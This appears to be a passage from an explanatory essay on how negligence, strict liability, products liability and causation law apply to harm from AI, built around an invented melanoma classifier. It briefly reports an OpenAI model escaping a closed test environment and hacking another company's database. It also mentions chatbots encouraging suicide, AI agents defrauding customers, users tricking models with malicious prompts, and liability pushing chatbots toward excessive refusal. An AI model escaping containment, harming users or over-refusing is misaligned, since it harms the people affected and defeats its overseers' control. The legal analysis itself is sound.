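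This argument concerns incentives and does not establish how often developers avoid tests. Records can also help a defendant. When a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health. Och advises companies that version histories and audit trails can help them contest causation, although she warns that plaintiffs may quote ambitious internal policies as promises the company broke. A careful developer therefore has reason to keep good records. The argument applies best to a developer that expects bad results and does not want to pay for the remedy, which is also the developer whose records an investigator most needs. The argument is stronger for chatbots than for medical devices, because device makers already answer to a regulator.

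### Can the law change the incentive?

The most direct way to stop companies from avoiding liability by keeping no records is to make the records mandatory, so that a missing file is itself a violation. The EU will take this approach with high-risk systems. It works best for specific facts, such as test results by skin tone. If a law only required companies to explain why a team stopped training, many would have a lawyer write the explanation.

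Penalties for destroying evidence help less. Once a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. But the duty usually begins long after the engineers have made their choices, and it cannot recover a conversation that managers deliberately held by telephone to avoid leaving a record.

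Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead raise the damages a losing developer owes if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm. In the invented case, doubling the award would raise the expected cost of not testing to $2 million. The company would then test and fix the classifier unless the delay cost more than $1.96 million. The penalty's effect depends on the patients' chance of winning. If that chance were 5% instead of 20%, the expected cost of not testing would be only $500,000, even with double damages.

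Lawmakers can also protect people who report problems. SB 53 covers employees who work on critical safety risks at frontier developers, and forbids their employers to punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report. The law would not protect the invented company's data engineer, because the company builds no frontier models.

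American hospitals can report medical errors confidentially to approved safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits. This lets staff speak more frankly but deprives injured patients of evidence, so the law leaves the original medical records open to discovery. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a failure while leaving its test results and training records available. SB 53 gives incident reports less protection. It exempts them from public-records requests to the state, which does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

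Independent testers could find evidence that a developer would rather not look for. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for developers that cause harm without having hired such testers, and personal liability for directors after certain catastrophes. He also explains that independence is hard to achieve, because former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test frontier models, and some probably still own shares in those companies. The testers also need the developers' permission to examine unreleased models, so they could lose access if they write a harsh report. He doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid evidence, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and give independent parties the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

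## What does reasonable care require of developers?

A patient's lawyer who has obtained the invented company's emails and test results still has to prove that the company was careless. She would normally sue for negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that such a claim has four elements:

- duty: the company owed the patient an obligation to take care;
- breach: it took less care than the law requires;
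- causation: its breach caused the harm;
- injury: the patient suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

A plaintiff must show that each element of negligence is more likely than not. A company that tests carelessly but harms nobody has not committed negligence, just as a driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no damages.

### Duty

Duty is rarely in dispute when a machine-learning system causes bodily harm, because American courts generally recognise a duty not to create unreasonable physical risks to others. The duty can extend to crimes that a company's carelessness makes possible. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida decision that anyone who holds anthrax must take care to prevent someone from stealing it and killing people with it. He thinks a developer could similarly be liable if it failed to protect the weights of a dangerous model and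 a thief used them to kill.

Courts are much less willing to recognise a duty when the victim has lost only money or suffered only distress. A rejected loan applicant would therefore usually lose a negligence case, even if the developer had trained the lender's model carelessly, and might have to rely on discrimination law. Ramakrishnan worries about two other cases in which the developer would probably owe no duty under existing law. In one, a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer. In the other, a chatbot's sexualised conversations cause a child severe distress that the developer could have foreseen.

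He proposes requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This requirement would help the defrauded customer but probably not the loan applicant, since an honest mistake about someone's creditworthiness is neither a crime nor a deliberate wrong.

### Reasonable care

The standard in most negligence cases is reasonable care, which means doing what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A jury usually decides what that is. Choi points out that even an unpaid hobbyist who trains a model could not plead ignorance of a common technique that any reasonably careful modeller knows. But nobody has to adopt new research until it is well established in practice. The invented company should therefore have known about testing by skin tone, which Buolamwini and Gebru made famous in 2018,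 but it would not have had to use the stage-attribution method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026.

The company might reply that its competitors' datasets also contain few images of dark skin. That would help its case, but it would not be a full defence, because courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care and make the final decision themselves. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when two of the barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"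 in adopting a new device.

Radios were cheap compared with barges full of coal, and labelling the company's test melanomas by skin tone would likewise have taken little work. If the whole industry skipped this step, a jury could find every company in it careless.

### Customary care

Courts have traditionally judged doctors by a different standard, called customary care. The jury decides only whether the doctor departed from accepted practice in the profession, and may not consider whether that practice was reasonable. The patient usually needs an expert witness to establish what the practice is. If doctors disagree, a doctor who follows a recognised minority view has still taken enough care.

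Choi stresses that this standard is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care, and that doctors did not earn it through prestige. Courts adopted it because some patients die even when their doctors do everything right, and juries can too easily find fault afterwards. One danger is that members of a profession may protect one another. Some commentators think American courts have gradually been moving doctors back towards the ordinary standard.

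The choice between customary and reasonable care could decide the patient's case. Suppose experts testified that most makers of skin-cancer classifiers take whatever images clinics offer and report only average results. The jury would have to accept this practice as adequate under customary care, but under reasonable care it could find the practice inadequate despite being common, as Hand did with the tugs.

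Choi would apply a customary care standard only to work that meets three conditions. The science is uncertain enough that practitioners have to rely on judgment, even competent practitioners sometimes cause serious harm, and society needs the service anyway. In *AI Malpractice*, he examines how far developers' main decisions meet the first condition.

### Settings, data and testing

Choosing a model's settings comes closest to professional judgment, because engineers find them largely by trial and error. But in practice the choice is fairly narrow. PyTorch, a popular toolkit, offers 21 ready-made loss formulas, and only a few suit any given task. An expert witness could tell a jury that a setting was far outside the normal range, but could rarely say that choosing one normal value over another was careless.

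Choi divides the possible faults in data into three kinds: incorrect, insufficient and illegitimate.

Data can be incorrect because someone labelled or cleaned it badly. Labelling takes some judgment, since people who invent their own labels use them inconsistently. ImageNet's creators avoided this by starting with an existing system of categories and finding pictures to fit it. A few random mistakes matter little in a large dataset, but consistent mistakes do not cancel out. Choi expects standard labelling schemes and certified datasets to remove much of the uncertainty. Skin cancer labels can already be checked well, because a laboratory can examine tissue from the mole. If the invented company never compared a sample of its labels with laboratory results, it would have trouble defending that omission as a professional judgment.

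It is harder to say how much data is enough. Choi cites a rule of thumb from a 2016 textbook that a model needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match human performance. The invented company had only 10,000 images, but this does not prove carelessness, since the amount needed depends on the task and many developers start from a model already trained on millions of other pictures. Developers who are short of data often make altered copies of their images, for example by rotating or flipping them. This can help, but copies of the 300 images of dark skin would still show the same moles. The patient's lawyer would do better to ask whether the company measured the effect of the shortage than to argue for a minimum number of images.

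People disagree most about illegitimate data. Some object to using certain data at all, such as faces for recognition systems. Others object to how a developer got the data, for instance without consent or in breach of copyright. Better procedures or payment could often fix those problems. Still others object to data that accurately records an unjust practice, such as biased policing. Negligence law handles many of these complaints poorly. If the company had used patients' photographs without permission, those patients might have a claim, but the lack of permission would not have caused anyone's melanoma to be missed.

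Choi sees testing as the best prospect for objective evidence. A conventional program can fail at any line, so a thousand successful runs may reveal little about the next one. A learned model usually responds similarly to similar inputs, which makes a well-chosen sample more informative. Developers also have standard measures for comparing results. Choi acknowledges that models often do worse in use than in tests, and that attackers can find inputs that make models behave strangely. The argument also holds only if the sample has no serious evaluation gaps.

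Choi finds that machine-learning developers have fewer decisions to make than conventional programmers and agree more about how to make them. His later essay adds that commercial developers use similar methods and form a fairly small community, so they may agree on "broad swaths" of standard practice. He would apply ordinary reasonable care where they agree and keep the customary standard for choices that still depend on judgment. Under this approach, the invented company could expect little deference, because counting melanomas by skin tone and breaking down test results do not require the kind of judgment that goes into choosing a learning rate.

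### Early aviation and strict liability

For now, however, *AI Malpractice* favours strict liability over either standard. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Choi's reason is that society can manage without AI, so AI does not yet meet the third condition.

Choi compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, classed flying as "ultrahazardous" in its summary of the law of civil wrongs, because aircraft were hard to control, could do terrible damage and were not yet a common means of transport. Flying had an obvious future, but operators still had to pay when an aircraft crashed. Courts gave up this rule as flying became safer and more common. Choi also doubts that AI developers should set their own standards when some of their most prominent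 leaders have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

His position has since softened, or at least its emphasis has changed. In his September 2024 essay, he argued that negligence is needed because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems. He thought customary care was arguably the better version of negligence, since practices were changing too fast for a single idea of reasonableness. Other scholars also defend fault-based rules. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma proposes a professional standard for AI developers, while Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin prefer negligence for its flexibility.

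The comparison with aviation has also become harder to apply to chatbots, because under the Institute's current summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. The comparison is still somewhat persuasive for the invented classifier, because dermatologists can examine moles without it.

### The Hand formula

Hand also proposed the best-known test of reasonable care, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand wrote that this depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if an accident happened (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

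B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is better understood as the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring.

Suppose that in the invented case, hospitals using the classifier see 50 melanomas a year among dark-skinned patients, and each missed case causes a loss of $150,000. The classifier catches 70% of them, or 35. Images from the two clinics that the company turned down would have cost $40,000, but assume that they would not have been enough on their own. A batch of images large enough to raise the catch rate to 82% costs $400,000, including the cost of delay. A second batch at the same price would raise it only to 84%. The company expects to replace the classifier after a year.

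| | Cost (B) | Melanomas caught, of 50 | Loss avoided (P × L) | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new images | – | 35 | – | – |
| First batch | $400,000 | 41 | 0.12 × 50 × $150,000 = $900,000 | Yes |
| Second batch | $400,000 | 42 | 0.02 × 50 × $150,000 = $150,000 | No |

The company was careless if it refused the first batch, but it could reasonably stop after buying that one. The formula works properly only if the jury considers each further step separately. A lawyer who presented the two batches as one precaution, costing $800,000 and avoiding $1.05 million in losses, would mislead the jury, because the first batch avoids $900,000 of those losses and the second only $150,000.

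The formula is therefore an answer to the developer's complaint that there is always more data to collect. It also applies to other precautions. A clear warning to hospitals that the classifier misses three in ten melanomas on dark skin would cost almost nothing, so the company should give one whether or not it collects more images.

### Unknown probabilities and unequal losses

The company would not know these figures so precisely before it bought the images. Suppose it thought the first batch had a 50% chance of raising the catch rate by 12 points and would otherwise do nothing. The expected benefit would be $450,000, just enough to justify the cost. At a 40% chance of success, it would be $360,000, and refusing would be reasonable. Few engineers could confidently tell a 40% chance from a 50% one. The problem is worse for a new kind of harm, because there are no past cases from which to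 estimate P.

The answer also depends on how long the classifier stays in use and on L, the loss per missed case. Over three years, the second batch would prevent three missed melanomas, worth $450,000, so reasonable care would require buying it. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If missing a melanoma raised a patient's risk of dying by 10 percentage points, the loss would be over $1 million per case, and the company should buy both batches even if the classifier were used for only one year.

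If a jury instead measured the loss mainly by lost earnings, a missed melanoma in a low-paid patient would count for less, and developers would owe less care to poorer groups. The formula also disadvantages small groups. With five melanomas a year instead of 50, the first batch would avoid losses of only $90,000, although each patient would face the same risk. A hospital might reasonably object to buying a classifier on those terms, and discrimination law might forbid some of them, but the formula alone does not prevent them.

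It also treats a dollar saved by the company as equal to a dollar lost by a patient. After the first batch, the classifier still misses nine melanomas a year on dark skin, at a total loss of $1.35 million. Because the company has taken reasonable care, it pays those patients nothing.

Juries do not usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is more useful for making both sides state their assumptions, such as the chance of success and the loss per patient.

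### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for every melanoma its classifier missed, so it would do Hand's calculation for itself. It would buy the first batch to avoid $900,000 in damages, but not the second. In theory, it would take the same precautions as under negligence, but it would also pay the $1.35 million for the nine remaining cases, and no jury would have to decide whether it had been careful enough.

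Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability at the frontier of AI development. As Ramakrishnan reports his argument, negligence law concerns the precautions a developer takes, not its decision to engage in a dangerous activity. If a model behaves in a harmful way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, no court can name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Weil also thinks victims will often be unable to prove that better testing would have prevented their injury.

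Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Courts already apply this idea outside machine learning. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket was too dangerous to play on a ground, "it should not be played there at all". In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing when the remaining risk is large. When the risk is small enough to be worth taking, releasing the model is reasonable, so victims get no compensation.

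His main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer had to pay for all such harm, it might train the chatbot to refuse far more often than is good for users. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

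Weil would subsidise useful kinds of AI to address this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change what the developer gains from refusing a particular question, and that a subsidy for each kind of answer would be very hard to run. This seems right about chatbots, but it is a weaker objection to strict liability for the hypothetical classifier, which does one thing for paying hospitals. The company could estimate the classifier's errors and include their cost in the price, though some hospitals might then not buy it.

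Choi argues that strict liability works well if developers know better than anyone else how to prevent harm, because it gives them a reason to use that knowledge. If they do not know how to prevent it at an acceptable cost, strict liability only penalises them for releasing the system. Critics who think AI is not ready for release may want that penalty.

Negligence has an advantage for anyone who wants an explanation as well as money. Under strict liability, the company could pay the patient without anyone asking why it stopped collecting images at 10,000. A patient who has to prove carelessness must find out what the managers knew and what they rejected. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies in which reputational damage from lawsuits deterred corporate misconduct more than the payouts did. But making injured people carry out expensive investigations for the public's benefit is hard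 on them. He therefore proposes that an obvious malfunction should be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's wealth

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt them. In his example, a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, but the developer has only $5 billion and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the expected losses.

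| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. But a developer that cared only about its own money would choose the basic one under strict liability, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion however large the disaster.

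A developer can escape liability under negligence by being careful, and Ramakrishnan says this gives it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. His figures support this only for the advanced programme. If courts accepted that programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and save $10 million compared with the basic one. But the advanced programme is not enough under Hand's formula, because another $150 million would avoid an expected loss of $800 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would do better to keep the basic programme and accept the 1% risk of bankruptcy. Negligence is therefore better than strict liability here only if courts require less care than they should, and neither rule gives this developer enough reason to prevent the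 catastrophe.

### Products liability

Supporters of products liability, the law on harm from defective goods, have long argued that an injured customer cannot be expected to know what went wrong in a factory. The California judge Roger Traynor made this point in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, and it applies even more obviously to a neural network. Ramakrishnan describes Catherine Sharkey as probably the most prominent advocate of products liability for AI, including for medical devices. In a forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham, Sharkey proposes products liability or strict liability for some AI harms, negligence for others, and no liability for the rest.

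Much of products liability resembles negligence, although people often call it strict. To show that the classifier's design was defective, a patient might have to prove that its risks outweighed its benefits compared with a feasible alternative, such as a classifier trained on the first batch of extra images. The jury would then weigh much the same costs and benefits as under Hand's formula. Some courts ask instead whether a product was less safe than consumers expect. This test could help the patient more, since few people would expect a medical device to miss three in ten melanomas on their kind of skin.

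Ramakrishnan is open to some strict products liability for AI but does not think it can replace negligence. Products liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked another company's online database. OpenAI had not sold the model to that company, so products liability would probably not cover the damage. He also worries that juries would focus on the finished product and what consumers want, and pay too little attention to the developer's procedures and to other people the product affects.

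Choi also points out that a developer can go on changing a chatbot every week, whereas a car is finished when it leaves the factory. This makes a chatbot look more like a service than a product. Courts have not settled whether AI systems count as products.

The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page of commentary on the American Law Institute's work, summarises an argument that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance. The argument is a reply to the many scholars who think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect because AI is so opaque, and who conclude that companies should pay regardless and insure themselves. If the argument is right, buyers of the invented classifier would pay more for the protection than a comparison of damages alone would suggest.

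### Standards and company policies as evidence

A jury needs a standard for judging what a careful developer would have done. Under the rule of negligence per se, a court may treat a company's violation of a safety statute or regulation as a breach in itself. The rule normally applies only if legislators meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. California's SB 53, for example, would not help the melanoma patient, because its safety duties concern catastrophes.

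A voluntary standard has less weight. Choi explains that compliance can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof, for the same reason that custom did not protect the tug owners. Failure to comply can likewise support the patient's case without deciding it. Much depends on how specific the standard is. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad goals such as safety, fairness and explainability, acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure them, and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A company could therefore claim to have followed it after almost any amount of testing. A rule requiring developers to report the catch rate for each skin type, with at least 300 melanomas in each group, would be much harder to evade.

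Choi suggests that experts could also compile lists of the worst practices, as they have begun to do in cybersecurity. Experts may find it easier to agree on these than on the best practices. Developers who disagree about how many images are enough might still agree that nobody should sell a medical classifier without checking its results by group.

A company's own policies can also be used against it. American courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but they do not treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would expose companies with the strictest rules to the most liability. If the invented company had a policy of testing on at least 200 melanomas from every major group, the policy would show that its managers knew such tests were useful and thought them affordable. They would have to explain why they accepted 30. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide,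 his family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week. If that is true, the original plan is evidence of how much testing the company thought necessary.

Federal courts generally do not let a victim use improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The invented company could therefore buy more images after the first missed melanoma without admitting that it should have bought them sooner.

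### The American Law Institute's project

In October 2024 the American Law Institute's council approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to set out how existing law should apply to harm from AI. The ALI Adviser identifies Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the project's reporters, who lead the drafting. Choi, Sharkey and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are also taking part.

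The Institute is best known for its restatements, which summarise rules that courts have already developed. Geistfeld said in an interview that courts have decided too few AI cases to restate, so the project will instead recommend principles based on existing law, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). The interview also covered what reasonable care requires in testing, monitoring and guardrails, and Geistfeld compared the difficulties with those in lawsuits over drugs, toxic chemicals and medical treatment.

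By early December 2026 the Institute had not adopted a final text, and its drafts were available only to members and participants. Its principles will not bind any court, but judges often follow the Institute's work when they have no precedent of their own. The principles cover only bodily injury and property damage, so they could help a patient whose melanoma the classifier missed, but not an applicant who was denied a loan because of a badly trained model.

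## How is causation proved and liability divided?

Suppose a jury agrees that the invented company was careless to refuse the first batch of extra images. To win, a patient whose melanoma the classifier missed must also show that the company's carelessness led to the mistake and that the mistake harmed her.

It is often easy to show that a system caused harm. When a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier, as Choi notes, there is little doubt that the driving system caused the crash. Causation is harder to prove for a diagnostic tool because a doctor makes the final decision. If the tool misses a cancer, the company behind it could argue that the doctor would have ignored an alarm, or that the cancer had already spread too far for treatment to help.

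Linking the harm to the careless decision is usually harder. Ramakrishnan explains that the careless aspect of a defendant's conduct must itself have caused the injury. The company can therefore admit that it should have bought the images and still claim that they would have made no difference to this patient.

### The but-for test

The patient has to show that the company's carelessness was more likely than not a but-for cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The jury must therefore imagine what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care.

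In the invented case, the first batch would have raised the catch rate on dark skin from 70% to 82%. The classifier that the company sold misses 30 of every 100 melanomas, and the better one would have missed 18. If the better one caught every melanoma that the sold one catches, it would also have caught 12 of those 30. (If it missed some that the sold one catches, it must have caught more than 12 of the 30 to reach 82%.) A patient who knows only that her melanoma was among the 30 can therefore show a 40% chance that the extra images would have saved her, which is not enough to prove causation. The classifier misses the melanomas of 15 patients each year, and the carelessness harms about six of them, but none of the 15 can prove that she is one of the six.

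She would do better with evidence about her own photograph. An expert could obtain similar images, train 20 classifiers with them, and count how many catch her melanoma. Because training involves chance, the expert should also train 20 without them. If 17 of the first group catch it and far fewer of the second do, she has a strong case. If 17 catch it in both groups, the original mistake was bad luck, and retraining without the extra images would have helped just as much. Courts have refused to hold people responsible for coincidences of this kind. In an 1899 Pennsylvania case, a tree fell on a tram whose driver was speeding. At a lawful speed the tram would have been somewhere else, but speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on trams, and the state's highest court did not count the driver's speed as a cause.

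To present such results in an American federal court, the patient must persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable. Judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Retraining is easier to defend on these grounds than a data attribution score, which only estimates the result of retraining. For either, she would need the company's data and code, which she might get through discovery.

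Proof is even harder when the developer's carelessness was a failure to test, which is one reason Weil prefers strict liability. The victim must then show that more testing would have led the developer to hold the model back or add safeguards. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a proper test would have revealed the invented classifier's weakness, a 75% chance that the company would then have warned hospitals, and a 70% chance that the warning would have led the patient's doctor to find the melanoma. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 47%.

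### How courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts have often made causation easier to prove when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, many courts presume that people would have heeded a warning that a company failed to give. In the example above, presuming that the doctor would have acted on the warning would raise the patient's chance from 47% to about 68%.

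Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), about a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after an overdose of a prescription drug. He reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Leaving out images of dark skin makes missed melanomas on dark skin more likely, so under this rule the invented patient's case would probably reach a jury despite her 40%.

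Courts can be generous in this way partly because a jury usually gives a single verdict on carelessness and causation together, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. In one case Ramakrishnan cites, a sailor fell overboard and his captain chose not to search for him. Nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed, but an appeals court still ordered full damages.

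A third option is to pay each patient for the chance she lost. Some American states allow this, mainly in claims against doctors. The table compares the three approaches, assuming that all 15 patients sue and that each lost $150,000.

| Approach | Each patient receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict but-for proof | $0 | $0 |
| Relaxed proof, and every patient wins | $150,000 | $2.25 million |
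| Payment for a 40% lost chance | $60,000 | $900,000 |

The carelessness cost patients $900,000 a year (six times $150,000), so only payment for the lost chance charges the company the right amount. Under strict proof, the company would pay nothing and have no financial reason to buy the images, even though Hand's formula requires it to. But payment for the lost chance gives the six patients whom the company harmed less than half of what they lost, and it gives the other nine money for harm the company did not cause. The lost-chance approach still seems the best of the three for a company whose errors are visible only in statistics.

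### Three suppliers of wrong labels

The but-for test can also fail when the facts are fully known. Suppose the invented company bought images from three suppliers, each of which had carelessly labelled 1,000 melanomas as harmless. Experiments show that 2,000 such labels are enough to make the classifier miss a patient's melanoma. Removing any one supplier's images would leave 2,000 wrong labels, and the classifier would still miss it. No single supplier is therefore a but-for cause, even though the three together caused the failure.

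The usual solution is the test that Porter and colleagues use, in which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the harm. The wrong labels from the first two suppliers are enough to cause the failure. Without the first supplier's labels, the 1,000 left in the set are too few. The first supplier is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. In an almost identical example in the American Law Institute's restatement on physical harm, three people lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, though any two would have been enough. The restatement treats all three as causes.

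This test can treat too many contributions as causes. If 2,005 wrong labels were needed, a fourth supplier with only ten would count as a cause, because adding its ten to the 2,000 from any two of the others would bring the total past 2,005. The Restatement deals with this by excusing trivial contributions. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because somebody has to find the threshold by retraining the classifier with different numbers of wrong labels, and real models seldom fail at a sharp threshold.

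Testing one supplier at a time would give each a score of zero, as with the 50 web pages that repeated a false claim, and each supplier could show its score to the jury. Shapley's rule would give each a third, because a supplier makes the difference only when it comes second in the order, which happens a third of the time.

Sometimes nobody can tell which supplier was involved. Some daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer years later, when they could no longer find out who had made the pills. In 1980 California's highest court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share, except from any company that could show it had not made the pills. A court could in principle divide responsibility in the same way for data labels that can't be traced to a supplier, but courts have rarely extended the idea beyond DES.

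### Foreseeability and the autonomous machine

A defendant can be a but-for cause of harm and still escape liability if the harm was too remote or unforeseeable. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause. For example, a careless driver who delays a commuter is not liable if the commuter has to take a later train and it crashes.

Choi considers several ways an AI developer might use this defence. It could blame a user who tricked the model with malicious prompts, but courts have sometimes held that developers should expect attackers. It could also blame a doctor who made a mistake while relying on a diagnostic tool, though it is unclear whether that would succeed. Choi thinks the developer has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

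He is much less persuaded by the argument that the model acted independently and so broke the chain of causation. As with moral blame, it is enough that the developer could foresee the general kind of harm, such as missed melanomas.

California has removed this defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law probably changes few results, because the argument was already weak. But it stops a hospital and a developer from both blaming the software, and leaves them to argue about each other's conduct.

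### Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction rule

Some accidents are themselves good evidence of carelessness. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

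One version of the doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version does little to identify careless AI developers. Another asks whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent, which he considers more useful but too vague. He would therefore add a more specific rule: if a model clearly malfunctions, the victim may take her case to a jury without any further evidence of carelessness. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

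- The model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.
- The model violates a clear and concrete expectation of safety.

A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would qualify under either. The rule would also help victims who cannot find an independent expert witness.

The rule would help the melanoma patient less. Even an excellent classifier misses some melanomas, so a single miss is not clearly a malfunction. She could argue that missing 30% of melanomas on dark skin violates a clear expectation of safety, but she would need the company's test results to know the figure. The rule also covers only carelessness, so she would still have to prove that the carelessness caused her injury, with whatever help the court allowed.

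Many American states already have a similar rule for product defects. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded in 2017, even though someone had modified the car.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but she does not have to show that a careless decision caused her injury, which is the hardest thing to prove in an American negligence case.

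This can change the result. Under the text from the Council of the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a court held that dark-skinned patients may expect the invented classifier to work as well for them as for everyone else, which would mean catching 94.7% of their melanomas. A classifier that good would have caught at least 82% of the melanomas that the actual one missed. The chance that it would have caught this patient's melanoma rises from 40% to at least 82%, because the court compares the classifier with what she was entitled to expect rather than with what a reasonable amount of extra data would have achieved. The company might answer that its instructions disclosed the 70% detection rate for these patients, since courts must take instructions into account when deciding what people may expect.

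The Directive also helps her to get evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand if that is proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets, but can protect them by keeping the evidence confidential. Several presumptions then apply, all of which the company may rebut:

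- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

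The last of these matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact. It may add little where claimants already had to show only that something was more likely than not. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

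European courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. The same reasoning would suit a classifier whose failures can be seen only in its results for a group.

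A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might have protected a developer whose fine-tuned model began giving violent answers before researchers had described emergent misalignment, but not the invented company, which could have found its defect by counting. The Directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a loan applicant cannot use it to claim for being rejected. It also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

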